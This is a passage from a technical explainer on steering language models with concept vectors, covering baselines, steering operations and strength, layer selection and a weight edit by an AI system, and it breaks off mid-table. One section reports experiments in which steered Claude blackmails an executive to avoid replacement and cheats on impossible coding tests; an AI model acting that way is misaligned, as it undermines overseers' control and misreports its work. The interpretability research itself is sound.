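Removing u lowered the success rate of vectors averaged over the prompt and answer from 0.521 to 0.305 in Gemma, from 0.231 to 0.149 in Llama and from 0.527 to 0.334 in Qwen. For answer-only vectors, it fell by 0.03 to 0.07, from a much lower starting point. This shows that the two kinds of vector share a useful component. But u steers towards the same target, so we would expect removing it to weaken any vector for that target, whatever u represents about timing.

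### Tail subtraction

An activation from just before the behaviour also reflects the final question and the unfinished sentence. To remove this part, Ye and colleagues run the model a second time on the last question and the start of its answer, without the instruction and examples. They call this part of the prompt the tail, and subtract its activation:

v = mean(full prompt − tail alone)

For example, the full prompt might ask for sentences about dogs, give three examples and end with "During the week, I feel less stressed with my". The tail keeps the final question and those words, but nothing in it indicates that the sentence should be about a dog. Activations on the full prompt and on the tail have an average cosine similarity of 0.77 in Gemma, which means that much of the full prompt's activation is unrelated to the target.

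The table compares this with using no baseline and with the usual baseline, a separate set of prompts that lead to neutral answers.

| Model | No baseline | Neutral prompts | Tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.288 | 0.601 | 0.863 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.168 | 0.348 | 0.546 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.406 | 0.584 | 0.725 |

All three columns use means of activations at the last token, so the gain comes from the baseline rather than the position. Tail subtraction is a form of matched pairing. The two texts end in the same words, so the effect of those words cancels. It also raised Gemma's success rate with principal component vectors, from 0.769 with neutral prompts to 0.862.

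The full prompt and the tail don't match completely, because only the full prompt has an earlier conversation. The vector may therefore include whatever distinguishes a later question from an opening one. Comparing against neutral prompts cancels that difference, but those prompts end in different words. Putting a neutral instruction and neutral examples before the same tail would match both the earlier conversation and the final words.

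### The token that names an object

The best token may also be the word inside the text that the concept applies to. Gangloff's ordinary concept vectors, built from the last tokens of texts about a structure, don't distinguish objects that belong to the structure from objects that don't.

Gangloff tried two other mean differences. The statement direction uses statements such as "ℤ is a field". It is the mean activation at the last token for objects that belong to the structure, minus the mean for objects that don't. The question direction is the same difference for questions such as "Is ℤ a field?", but with activations taken at the last token of the object's name.

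The table gives the AUROC for separating objects that belong to a structure from other objects in the same branch of mathematics. Gangloff excluded the object being scored from the data used to build the two new directions. The texts about objects never name a structure from the object's branch.

| Model and text scored | Concept vector | Statement direction | Question direction |
|---|---|---|---|
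| 7B, texts about objects | 0.48–0.61 | 0.55–0.67 | 0.85–0.89 |
| 7B, questions | 0.45–0.49 | 0.58–0.64 | 0.84–0.87 |
| 32B, texts about objects | 0.54–0.59 | 0.55–0.76 | 0.73–0.89 |
| 32B, statements | 0.45–0.67 | 0.80–0.91 | 0.66–0.73 |
| 32B, questions | 0.44–0.52 | 0.60–0.70 | 0.82–0.89 |

The question direction recovers much of what the ordinary vector misses. It also carries over to ordinary texts about the objects, while the statement direction works well mainly on statements.

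Neither direction passes a stricter test on the texts about objects. Gangloff chose six pairs of similar objects in which only one object belongs to a given structure. For example, ℤ/5 is an integral domain but ℤ/6 isn't. Each direction got at most two of the six pairs right, as did the ordinary vector. A pair counted as right only if the confidence interval for the difference excluded zero, so some of the failures may be inconclusive rather than wrong.

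The token at which the questions are read may explain why the AUROC can be high while these pairs fail. "Is ℤ a field?" and "Is ℤ a group?" are identical up to ℤ, so the model's activation at ℤ is the same in both. The question direction is therefore the difference between the average activations for two lists of names, drawn from 77 objects in three branches of mathematics. A direction that separated familiar number systems from everything else would score well for several algebraic structures but wouldn't distinguish ℤ/5 from ℤ/6.

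Gangloff suggests choosing the token according to where the concept appears. An emotion usually applies to a whole text, a property is tied to the name of the object that has it, and a relation may need the names of both objects. The evidence for this rule is still indirect, because the question direction differs from the ordinary vector in its texts and baseline as well as its token. Gangloff proposes building a vector from every combination of token, texts and baseline, for several kinds of concept, to find out how much the token contributes.

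## Steering by adding or removing a direction

The effect of steering depends on the concept vector's direction, how researchers apply it, how strongly they apply it, and which tokens they change. Adding a vector only 5% as long as a typical activation can more than triple how often Claude blackmails someone in a test scenario, while steering too strongly turns a model's text into gibberish.

### Four ways to change an activation

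Let u be the concept vector scaled to length 1, and x the activation we want to change.

- Adding: x′ = x + αu. Every activation moves by the same amount, α. A negative α pushes away from the concept.
- Projecting out: x′ = x − (x · u)u. This removes the part of x along u and leaves the rest alone.
- Clamping: x′ = x + (t − x · u)u. This sets the dot product with u to a target t. Projecting out is clamping with t = 0.
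- Rotating: x′ = ‖x‖(γu + √(1 − γ²)·w). Here w is a vector of length 1 along the part of x perpendicular to u. This sets the cosine with u to γ and keeps the length of x.

For example, take u = (1,0) and x = (3,4), so that w = (0,1).

| Operation | Result | Length | Cosine with u |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (3,4) | 5.00 | 0.60 |
| Add 5 units | (8,4) | 8.94 | 0.89 |
| Project out | (0,4) | 4.00 | 0.00 |
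| Clamp to 6 | (6,4) | 7.21 | 0.83 |
| Rotate to a cosine of 0.8 | (4,3) | 5.00 | 0.80 |

Addition shifts activations by the same amount whether or not the text already has the concept. This may be why Im and Li found that it worsened results on questions where the model already favoured the target answer. Clamping doesn't change an activation that is already at the target.

Projecting out a direction doesn't necessarily make a text neutral, because activations aren't centered on zero. In the toy model from the start, the average dot product with u is 4.43 for wedding texts and 1.26 for texts on other subjects. Projecting out u sets a text's dot product to zero, which makes the text less wedding-like than either of the other texts. Clamping the dot product to 1.26 would instead match the average for texts on other subjects.

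### How strong a push is

Let k = α/N be the strength as a fraction of N, the average activation length at that layer. If an activation has length N and is perpendicular to u, adding kN units along u changes its cosine with u from 0 to k/√(1 + k²) and multiplies its length by √(1 + k²). At k = 0.05, the activation turns by about 3 degrees and its length barely changes. At k = 0.5, the cosine is 0.45 and the activation is 12% longer. At k = 2, the cosine is 0.89 and the length has more than doubled.

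In a model with 4,096 numbers per activation, the cosine between two random directions has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1/√4096, or about 0.016. A cosine of 0.05, which is about three degrees from perpendicular, is therefore about three standard deviations from the mean, though real activations are not spread evenly in all directions.

The effects of adding a vector at several layers accumulate, because each layer adds its output to the same residual stream. Using a strength of 0.1 at ten layers adds roughly as much of the vector to the stream as using a strength of 1 at one layer, unless the layers in between counteract it. A published strength is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how many layers it was applied at.

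The choice of tokens matters for the same reason. Some researchers steer the activations at every token as the model writes. Others steer only the activations for part of the prompt, which affect the reply through attention. This may change how the model represents the prompt rather than the style of its answer.

Steering more strongly along a direction may not produce more of the same concept. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, used gradient descent to find a single direction that steers a model towards a different task at each of four strengths. He also found two vectors that each steer towards their own task but towards an unrelated third task when added together. Because he trained these vectors to behave this way, it's unclear how often a mean difference would do the same. Still, we can't assume that a vector tested at one strength has the same kind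 of effect at another.

### Why large strengths break the text

Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, analysed steering in a simplified language model that turns each context into one vector and multiplies it by a matrix to get a score for every token. They assume that the model has learned its training data perfectly and that each concept is a separate set of tokens. For a token z, let M(z) be its average log-probability in contexts with the concept minus its average log-probability in contexts without it. Under these assumptions, adding α times the mean difference changes the probability of z from p(z) to

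p(z)·e^(αM(z)) / Σ p(z′)·e^(αM(z′))

where the sum runs over all tokens. Suppose a prompt has three possible next words: "wedding", with M = 4, "party", with M = 2, and "meeting", with M = 0.

| α | "wedding" | "party" | "meeting" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.43 |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.14 | 0.03 |
| 3 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.00 |

As α grows, the probability of "party" rises and then falls. A token gains probability as long as its M is above the probability-weighted average M of all tokens, and that average rises with α. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that every token follows this pattern except those with the highest M, which always gain, and those with the lowest, which always lose. The prompt affects the result only through p(z), which stays fixed while the other factor grows exponentially, so by α = 3 the model would write "wedding" after almost any prompt.

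Steering is therefore useful over a range of strengths where words related to the concept have become likely but the probability is still spread over several of them. This range depends on the prompt, because a prompt that already makes "wedding" likely needs less steering. Taimeskhanov and colleagues also checked their predictions on eleven language models.

A very large α can also make real models fail because most of them rescale an activation to a standard length before each layer uses it. When α is that large, x + αu points almost exactly along u, so after rescaling, the next layer receives nearly the same input at every steered token, and that input carries little information about the text.

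The range of useful multipliers can be narrow. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) added mean-difference vectors at layers 0 to 15 of Qwen3.5-27B and had the 313 responses graded for coherence. At a multiplier of 1, all were coherent, but only one met the paper's criterion for misaligned behaviour. The coherent share fell to 20% at a multiplier of 3 and to 1% at 5.

Steering also affects some models more badly than others. In *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026), some stay coherent, some repeat a few words and some produce nonsense, including a Qwen model that switched to Chinese. The paper measures quality by perplexity, which is low when another language model assigns high probability to the text. Nonsense has high perplexity, but repetitive text has low perplexity because it is easy to predict, so a user who relied on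 perplexity alone would mistake it for good output.

One remedy is to steer toward a target projection onto the direction instead of adding a fixed multiple of it. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) compares a fixed coefficient with two methods that do this. As the coefficient rose, the total change to the activations stayed fairly constant under the two targeted methods, and the projections stayed much closer to their targets than they did with the fixed coefficient.

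### Separating angle from length

Adding a vector to an activation changes both the activation's direction and its length. In *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, Aparin and Gaintseva (2026) tested which change matters, using mean differences for truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity in seven models with 1 to 70 billion parameters.

Linear probes given activations rescaled to length 1 did almost as well as probes given the original activations, while probes given only the length were close to chance. The information about these concepts is therefore in the activation's direction, which seems to favour steering by rotation over steering by addition.

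They then held the angle fixed and varied the length by multiplying the rotated activation by a factor β between 0.9 and 1.2. This hardly changed the amount of the concept in the output, but it did change the fluency. At a cosine of 0.7, the strongest setting, perplexity in every test was lowest at β = 1.2 rather than at the original length (β = 1), and lengthening the activations cut perplexity by a factor of up to 1.8.

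In the earlier example, rotating (3,4) to a cosine of 0.8 with the concept direction gives (4,3), which shrinks the part unrelated to the concept from 4 to 3. Adding 2.33 units of the direction reaches the same cosine at (5.33,4), which leaves the unrelated part unchanged but makes the activation a third longer. Addition therefore also rotates the activation, but with a β that depends on the activation.

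Aparin and Gaintseva suggest that a longer activation has more room for information about the context. But multiplying by β scales the concept and the context equally, so in a model that rescales its inputs, the next layer would receive the same vector either way. A longer activation does reduce the relative effect of everything later layers add, which might stabilise the text by limiting how much those layers can change the activation in response to an unusual input. The experiment doesn't distinguish between the two explanations.

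The same study found that activation lengths vary much more between texts in Gemma than in Llama or Qwen. A vector scaled to the average length is therefore large relative to some Gemma activations and small relative to others.

### What emotion vectors do to stated preferences

Sofroniew and colleagues tested whether their emotion vectors affect which activities Claude says it prefers. They wrote 64 activities and asked Claude to choose between the two in every ordered pair, 4,032 in all. From the choices they computed an Elo score for each activity, the kind of rating used for chess players. "Be trusted with something important to someone" scored 2465, formatting data into tables scored 1374, and defrauding elderly people scored 583.

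They then asked Claude how it would feel about each activity and took the emotion readings on the words that described the activity. The readings for "blissful" correlated with the Elo scores at 0.71, and the readings for "hostile" at −0.74.

To test whether the vectors could also change the choices, the researchers split the activities into two halves and steered only on the words describing activities in one half, at a strength of 0.5 across the middle layers. "Blissful" raised the Elo scores of the steered activities by 212 points on average, and "hostile" lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, Claude would then choose a steered activity over a previously equal rival 77% of the time with "blissful" and 15% with "hostile".

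Sofroniew and colleagues repeated this with 35 emotions. The correlation between an emotion's reading and the Elo scores predicted how much steering with that emotion changed the scores (r = 0.85). General disruption can't explain this, because vectors of the same strength had opposite effects. The figure is probably higher than it would be for randomly chosen emotions, since they picked the 35 to cover both strongly positive and negative cases.

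How the vectors act is less clear. Adding the "blissful" vector to the words "format data into tables" may change the model's representation of what the activity is, rather than its preference for the activity.

A stated preference may also differ from behaviour. Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, applied the same steering to four models while the models answered questionnaires about risk and while they performed risk-taking tasks. Largely separate directions controlled the answers and the actions. The Elo results are therefore weak evidence about what Claude would do.

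### What they do to behaviour

Two other experiments by Sofroniew and colleagues measured the model's actions. In the blackmail scenario, Claude plays an AI assistant that learns from company emails that it is about to be replaced and that the executive in charge is having an affair. They used an early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 because the final version never resorted to blackmail in this scenario, as it too often recognised that it was being tested.

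The other experiment used programming tasks with tests that no honest solution can pass. Claude could say so or cheat, for example by writing code that works only on the test cases. In one task, it had to sum a list of numbers impossibly fast. The table gives the rates of blackmail and of cheating on that task at a steering strength of 0.05.

| Steering | Blackmail | Cheating |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 30% |
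| Towards "desperate" | 72% | 100% |
| Away from "desperate" | 0% | 0% |
| Towards "calm" | 0% | 0% |
| Away from "calm" | 66% | 100% |

Across all seven programming tasks, the cheating rate rose from about 5% to about 70% as the steering strength of the "desperate" direction increased from −0.1 to +0.1. It fell from about 65% to about 10% as the strength of the "calm" direction increased over the same range.

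These effects are large for such weak steering, and they match the meanings of the vectors. Steering toward either "happy" or "sad" lowered the blackmail rate, so the effects don't depend only on whether an emotion is pleasant. Steering away from "nervous" raised the rate, and Claude then expressed few moral doubts.

At higher strengths, however, a falling blackmail rate can be mistaken for better behavior. Blackmail peaked at a strength of about 0.025 for "angry" and then declined. At 0.1, Claude was so angry in its writing that it told the whole company about the affair, which left it with nothing to threaten to reveal. Strong steering away from "calm" often had the same result.

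Steering with the "desperate" vector also led Claude to cheat on the list task in calm, methodical prose that showed no sign of the steering. Steering away from "calm" was easier to notice because it produced outbursts in capital letters. Reading the output is therefore not a reliable way to check whether a vector is affecting the model's behaviour.

Fixing one problem with a vector can cause another. When users pressured Claude to change its mind, steering towards "happy", "loving" or "calm" made it more sycophantic, and steering away from them made it harsher. One user believed that their paintings predicted disasters. Claude normally explained politely that people remember coincidences. With "loving" at a strength of 0.1, it encouraged the belief, and with "calm" at −0.1, it swore at the user and told them to see a psychiatrist immediately.

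### Persona vectors

In 2025, Runjin Chen and colleagues used the mean difference to find directions for character traits such as sycophancy and hallucination (making up facts). They called these directions persona vectors. A language model writes the contrasting prompts from a description of the trait, so building a new vector takes little manual work.

They used the vectors for three purposes. First, they read the activation along the vector at the end of a prompt to predict when the reply was likely to show the trait. Second, they subtracted the vector while the model was writing to suppress the trait. Third, they added the vector during fine-tuning on data that would otherwise teach the model the trait. Because the added vector already supplies the shift that fine-tuning on this data would produce, training has to change the weights less in that direction. After they removed the vector,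 the model showed less of the trait than it would have after ordinary fine-tuning.

Chen and colleagues mostly suppressed traits, which is easier than amplifying them. *Steering at the Source* (2026) tested both in Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, at the layers Chen and colleagues had recommended. Amplifying a trait made text incoherent at lower steering strengths, and more abruptly, than suppressing one did. Standard tests of knowledge and fluency did not predict this incoherence, so a model can pass them and still write badly when steered.

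### Prompting against steering

Asking a model for something is often easier than changing its activations. Wu and colleagues compared the two in AxBench, the benchmark on which the mean difference scored highest at detecting concepts. For each of 500 concepts per layer, they steered the Gemma models towards the concept while the models answered ten ordinary instructions. Another language model gave each answer three scores of 0, 1 or 2, for how well it included the concept, how well it followed the instruction and how fluent it was.

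The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three scores, so one low score reduces it sharply. Scores of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, and scores of 2, 2 and 0 give 0. An answer that puts the concept into every sentence but ignores the question therefore scores 0. To choose the steering strength fairly, Wu and colleagues picked the value that scored best on half of the instructions and reported its score on the other half.

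Prompting did better than every steering method, and fine-tuning came second. Among methods that steer with a single direction, only ReFT-r1, which trains its direction, was competitive with prompting and fine-tuning. The mean difference did much worse than all three but better than sparse autoencoders.

This comparison suits prompting because each concept came with a written description that one could paste into a prompt. Steering might do better when a concept is hard to put into words or a prompt is easy to override. Wu and colleagues cite jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's instructions, as one reason to want an alternative to prompting.

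The mean difference also has newer alternatives. *Steering Language Models with Weight Arithmetic* fine-tunes one copy of a model to show a behaviour and another to show its opposite, then subtracts one set of weight changes from the other. Adding the result to the model's weights often generalized to new situations better than activation steering did. Hewitt argues that vectors trained by gradient descent steer better than mean differences while preserving the quality of the text. Both alternatives require training, whereas a mean difference requires only recorded activations. The mean difference is therefore a good method to try first, but a poor choice when the quality of the result justifies the extra work of training.

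### Uneven effects and damage elsewhere

A steering vector's average effect hides a lot of variation between prompts. In 2024, Daniel Tan and colleagues found that some prompts responded strongly to a vector while others didn't respond or moved the wrong way. According to Braun, they also found that vectors often worked poorly once the prompts were reworded. Braun and colleagues later measured similar wrong-way shifts in Llama 2. They also list refusal among the behaviours that have a linear direction in a model's activations.

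Steering also affects abilities unrelated to the concept. At a multiplier of 1 or −1, Panickssery and colleagues' vectors lowered Llama 2's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, by only a couple of percentage points, but larger multipliers visibly damaged its writing. In 2024, Asa Cooper Stickland and colleagues reported worse losses, in some cases about as large as those from halving the computation used to train the model. A small loss on a multiple-choice test doesn't rule out larger damage to long answers, where steering acts on every token and the model continues from text that includes its earlier mistakes.

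### A weight edit that amounts to steering

Researchers can also build a steering vector permanently into a model's weights. In *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* (November 2026), Takehi, Teoh and colleagues asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to make a small open model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, better at mathematics without any training. Astra changed 0.016% of Qwen's weights, and Qwen's score on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, rose from 7.9% to 48.1%. Takehi and colleagues presented this as evidence that language models can directly read and write the weights of other networks.

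The small model's main problem was that it got stuck repeating the same few lines. On 93% of the problems it reached the limit of 32,768 tokens without an answer, and the edit reduced this to 33%. Barry (2026), in *Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?*, explains how the edit works:

1. Astra wrote four pairs of short texts. One text in each pair reasons productively, and the other repeats itself.
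2. It recorded the activations at one layer, subtracted the mean for the productive texts from the mean for the looping ones, and scaled the result to length 1. This is the direction u.
3. It edited the MLP, the part of a layer that processes each token separately, at layers 15 and 19. The MLP ends with a matrix W, which turns 3,584 internal numbers, h, into the vector Wh that the layer adds to the residual stream.
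4. It changed columns of W by the formula w′ = w − α(u · w)u.

The edit multiplies each edited column's component along u by 1 − α. At α = 1 this removes the component, which is the same as projecting u out of the columns' output. At α = 6 the component is five times as large and points the other way, so columns that pushed the model towards looping now push it away.

Astra tried several versions on practice problems:

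| Edit | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | about 9% |
| All columns, α = 1 | 33% |
| All columns, α = 2 | 43% |
| All columns, α = 3 | 48% |
| Random direction | 12.5% |
| 64 columns per layer, α = 6 | 55% |

The 64 columns were the ones that wrote most strongly along u on looping text. Reversing only these probably helps because reversing every column also reverses the ones that were pushing away from loops.

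Since every column changes by a multiple of u, the edit adds (s · h)u to the residual stream, where s lists those multiples. This is the addition formula with a strength that depends on the token. Wang, Hsu and colleagues (2026) make this equivalence the main point of *A closer look at “Sparks of Weight-Space Programming”* and conclude that Astra had combined known steering methods with well-chosen synthetic texts, rather than editing weights in a new way. Honnibal (2026) adds in *The 'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post is misleading* that Astra did this by writing Python programs, whereas in other experiments it read raw weights.

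Treating the edit as steering makes it easier to improve. Wang, Hsu and colleagues kept the direction u and trained the vector s, which sets the strength, and this made the edit more effective. Barry chose s with a linear program that pushes looping tokens away from u and leaves productive ones almost unchanged. The resulting edit needed only eight columns per layer and scored 51.7% on MATH-500, compared with 50.9% for Astra's edit in the same test.

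The two analyses differ somewhat on how much the texts matter. Wang, Hsu and colleagues found that Astra's short synthetic texts worked substantially better than the small model's own writing. When Barry built u from the model's own writing, the score was 47.8%, only about 4 points lower.

Adding a fixed vector can also steer a model. In *A Bias in Disguise*, Syed (2026) used gradients to choose which weights to edit in the same model. The edits concentrated on internal numbers that hardly vary from token to token. If such a number h is nearly constant, so is s · h, and the edit adds almost the same vector at every token. Syed confirmed this by adding three fixed vectors to the unedited model, which gave the same accuracy as an edit confined to those numbers.

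The gain in mathematics mostly recovers ability that the model already had. According to Novaknown's *GPT-6 Astra's 6x Math Gain on Qwen Was a Fix* (2026), the unedited model scores 44% to 52% when users turn off its default long reasoning mode. On Gemma 3 270M, which rarely loops, Astra's edits raised the score from 6.8% to at most 7.7%.

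## Which layers to steer at

The best layer for steering with a concept often differs from the best layer for reading it. The model may not have formed the concept yet if we add the vector too early, and few layers remain to process the change if we add it too late.

### The trade-off

A fear vector from an early layer may represent little more than the word "afraid". The drawbacks of steering late are clearest at the last layer. No attention follows a change made after that layer, so the change can affect other tokens only through the next word the model writes. Apart from rescaling, it also shifts the score of each possible next word by the same amount regardless of context.

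In their study of emotion, Wang and colleagues write the trade-off as a formula:

effect at layer L ∝ max(0, p(L) − θ) × max(0, L_max − L − τ)

Here p(L) is a probe's accuracy at layer L, and L_max is the last layer. Steering has an effect only when accuracy is above θ and more than τ layers remain. Suppose a model has layers 0 to 27, and accuracy rises steadily from 0.20 to 0.875. With θ = 0.5 and τ = 0, the effect is zero up to layer 12, where accuracy reaches 0.5, and zero again at layer 27. It peaks halfway between layers 12 and 27, at layers 19 and 20, although the probe is most accurate at layer 27.

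They fitted θ and τ separately to each of three models. The formula matched the best steering layer exactly in Qwen2.5-Omni, missed it by one layer in Phi-4-Multimodal and missed it by nine in MiniCPM-o-4.5. The two successes are weak evidence, because two parameters were adjusted to match a single layer in each model. The failure is more informative, because no values of θ and τ could have prevented it. The formula's second factor shrinks with depth, so the formula can never put the steering peak after the reading peak, but in MiniCPM reading works best at layer 10 and steering works best at layer 19.

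### Where the peaks fall

To find the peaks, Wang and colleagues steered at one layer at a time and had a separate classifier rate the emotion in the model's text. They steered with mean differences between emotional and neutral samples, after removing two principal components.

| Model | Layers | Best reading layer (depth) | Best steering layer (depth) | Correlation between the curves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
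| Qwen2.5-Omni | 28 | 27 (1.00) | 20 (0.74) | 0.45 |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 32 | 25 (0.81) | 15 (0.48) | 0.55 |
| MiniCPM-o-4.5 | 36 | 10 (0.29) | 19 (0.54) | 0.36 |

The best reading layer ranges from 0.29 to 1.00 of the model's depth, while the best steering layer stays between 0.48 and 0.74. Wang and colleagues call the steering band an architectural invariant, but three models are too few to support that claim. Three depths chosen at random would fall within a band this narrow about 17% of the time. MiniCPM also hardly responded to steering. Adding the joy vector at four layers raised the classifier's probability of joy by only 0.022, with a confidence interval that included zero, so the choice of its best steering layer may be mostly noise.

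The gap between the peaks also overstates how much the curves disagree. In Qwen, the probe had already reached 95% of its best accuracy by layer 20, the best layer for steering, so choosing the start of the plateau instead of its highest point would have picked the right layer. Before comparing the models, Wang and colleagues had decided to count the curves as separate if their correlation was below 0.30 or their peaks were at least five layers apart. All three models met only the second criterion. Their correlations were positive, so layers that read better also tended to steer better.

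The reading curve is also unusual because it shows how well a probe trained on speech or pictures works on text. A probe trained on text could peak at a different layer.

### The 26-fold gap

Wang and colleagues report that steering in the middle layers is about 26 times as effective as steering at the best reading layer. The figure comes from an experiment on Qwen with 30 prompts, in which every steered layer received a push of 0.12 times the activation's length:

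| Layers steered | Change in probability of joy | 95% interval | Change with a random direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 14, 18 and 22 | +0.549 | +0.393 to +0.693 | −0.098 |
| 18 | +0.152 | −0.004 to +0.313 | −0.067 |
| 27 | +0.021 | −0.078 to +0.128 | +0.019 |

The 26-fold gap is the score for steering at four layers (0.549) divided by the score for steering at layer 27 alone (0.021). Steering at four layers may have added about four times as much of the vector in total. The layer 27 score is also too close to zero for the ratio to be meaningful. If it had been 0.005, the gap would have been 110-fold.

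Comparing layer 18 with layer 27 keeps the number of layers the same and gives a ratio of about 7. But the interval for layer 18 includes zero. If we treat the two results as independent, the interval for their difference runs from about −0.06 to +0.32, so this experiment alone can't show that layer 18 is better.

The sweep over all 28 layers gives better evidence, with 20 prompts and five runs per prompt at each layer. Joy rose most at layer 18 (+0.194), anger at layer 17 (+0.079) and sadness at layer 20 (+0.040). The effects were near zero in the first six layers and the last three. Picking the best of 28 layers inflates these numbers somewhat, but the three peaks lie close together. Steering at four layers was almost three times as effective as steering at the best single layer, but used up to four times the total push. Separating the effect of position from that of strength would require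 dividing the same total push among different numbers of layers.

The size of the effect also depends on the judge. When GPT-5.5 rated the text generated from 150 prompts, four-layer steering raised the ratings for joy by 0.246 and those for anger and sadness by only about 0.02 each.

### Trained vectors at different depths

A mean difference might steer badly at a late layer because it is a poor vector for that layer, not because the layer is too late. Cai, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Steer, Steering to See*, avoided this problem by training a vector for each layer. They froze the original model and trained only the added vectors, so that the original model's output would match that of a version improved by reinforcement learning at tasks such as mathematics and coding. Each vector was the same for every token and text.

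On most tasks, vectors at layers 5 to 20 recovered more than 85% of the improvement. In Qwen3-4B, these vectors contain 40,960 numbers in total, about 0.001% of the model's parameter count.

Cai and colleagues trained a vector at one layer at a time, which worked well at low and middle layers but badly near the output. Training the weights of a single late layer worked about as well as training those of an earlier one, so late layers can produce the improvement. The gradients were also about as large at late layers as at early ones, so weak training signals don't explain the problem.

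The difference seems to be that a late vector can't adapt to its context. Cai and colleagues tested this by letting the strength vary between tokens:

x′ = x + σ(a · x)·b

Here b is a fixed direction, a is a trained vector that determines the strength, and σ is a function whose output in these experiments lay between 0 and 1. Letting the strength vary by token improved performance at all four late layers tested, while a version with the same number of trained values but a constant strength did not. At late layers, the strengths clustered near 0 and 1, so b was applied at almost full strength to some tokens and barely applied to others.

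They also converted each vector directly into word scores, skipping the remaining layers. For vectors from layers 2 to 20, the top-scoring items were mostly unrelated word fragments and symbols, and the scores were about as spread out as those of a random direction. From about layer 26, the top words included "Wait", "But", "perhaps" and "Alternatively", which suit a model that reconsiders its reasoning. These later vectors were easier to interpret as words but worse at steering.

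Suppose a late vector adds 5 to the logit of "Wait" at every token. Where "Wait" had a probability of 0.1%, this raises it to about 13%. That could help at the end of a doubtful step, but it would interrupt the model in the middle of an equation. With an earlier vector, the layers that follow can strengthen the effect in some places and weaken it in others. A list of plausible words is therefore a poor reason to choose a layer.

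### Choosing layers automatically

The surest way to choose a layer is to steer at each candidate and measure the result, but the number of combinations grows quickly when steering at several layers at once. Some methods instead choose layers using the activations already collected to build the vector. LayerNavigator (Sun et al., 2025) selects layers where the two groups are clearly separated and the pairs differ in consistent ways. TopoSteer (Nguyen et al.) selects layers where the pairs' differences are widely scattered. *Selective Steering* (Dang and Ngo, 2026) steers at every layer where the two group means fall on opposite sides of zero.

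| Method | Quantity computed at each layer | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| LayerNavigator | Separation along v plus average cosine of the pairs with v | Random layers | 1.4 points better on average |
| TopoSteer, main version | Length of the shortest network joining the pairs' differences | LayerNavigator | 0.1 points better on average |
| TopoSteer, unit-length version | The same, with every difference scaled to length 1 | LayerNavigator | 2.7 points better on average |
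| Selective Steering | Signs of the two group means along one shared direction | Rotation at every layer | More stable text in eight models |

The first three results are averages over tests in which Nguyen and colleagues steered five models towards six personas at one, two or three layers. Points are percentage points of probability on the answer that fits the persona.

LayerNavigator's score is

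S = B/(B + W) + C

where B is the variance between the two groups' average readings along v, W is the variance within the groups, and C is the average cosine between each pair's difference and the mean difference. If the average readings are 2 and −2, B is 4. The first term is then 0.8 when W is 1 and 0.5 when W is 4.

TopoSteer first standardises each number in the activations so that layers are comparable, then treats each pair's difference as a point. The score is the total length of the shortest set of lines between points that connects them all. For example, differences at (1,0), (1,3) and (5,0) are 3, 4 and 5 apart, and the two shorter lines connect all three points, so the score is 7. Scattering the points twice as widely around their mean would double the score to 14, but adding the same vector to every difference would leave it unchanged. After standardisation, the score therefore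 does not depend on the mean difference.

The unit-length version of TopoSteer won ten of 15 comparisons with LayerNavigator, while the main version won seven, lost seven and tied one. Most of the unit-length version's lead came from one model, Qwen2.5-3B, where it gained between 7 and 14 points. Its average gain in the other four models was only 0.5 points.

These results are hard to reconcile with the reasoning behind either method. Nguyen and colleagues argue that the lengths of the differences carry information that LayerNavigator doesn't capture, but the version that ignores those lengths did better. That version favours pairs that point in different directions, which is the opposite of what LayerNavigator's C favours. Both still beat random layers on average.

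The most striking example also conflicts with the rule of steering at middle layers. For conscientiousness in Qwen2.5-3B, LayerNavigator chose layers 21 to 23, and the model gave the target answer a probability of 52%. The unit-length version chose layers 33 to 35, at the end of this 36-layer model, which raised the probability to 85%. The test scores only one answer word, so late layers may do better here than they would when the model writes freely.

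Nguyen and colleagues also tried a method that uses trial steering to learn which layers to steer at. It averaged 81.3%, compared with 78.9% for TopoSteer's main version and 81.5% for the unit-length version. Running all six tasks took 15.9 minutes with trial steering and 8.4 minutes with TopoSteer, so a user with one model and one concept usually has time to test the layers directly.

Selective Steering computes a mean difference at every layer and keeps the difference with the highest average cosine similarity to the others. It then projects both group means onto this shared direction at each layer. In Qwen2.5-7B, both projections are near zero in the early layers, have opposite signs in the middle layers, and move closer together in the late layers.

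This rule depends on where zero lies. It skips a layer where the two means project to 5 and 3, but accepts one where they project to 0.1 and −0.1. Because activations share a large common offset, the rule could reject a layer that separates the groups well. Measuring from the midpoint between the means wouldn't help, because the signs would then be opposite at every layer where the means differ along the direction.

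Dang and Ngo used Selective Steering to steer refusal in eight models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. They rotated the activations through a full circle in steps of 10 degrees, and perplexity never crossed their threshold for unstable text. With two earlier rotation methods, it often did, especially in small models. Selective Steering also changed refusal more reliably in several models. But it uses a new form of rotation that preserves the activation's length, so we can't tell from this comparison how much of the improvement comes from the choice of layers.

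### Asking the model whether it notices

Depth also affects whether the model reports that something has changed. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey tells a model that a researcher can inject "thoughts" into its activations. He then adds a concept vector, such as the one for bread, and asks whether the model detects an injected thought and what the thought is about. In control trials he adds nothing, so a claim to detect a thought is a false alarm.

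The table gives results from this study and two that followed it. Strength is the factor multiplying the concept vector, so its values are not comparable between models.

| Model | Layer | Strength | Reports a thought | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
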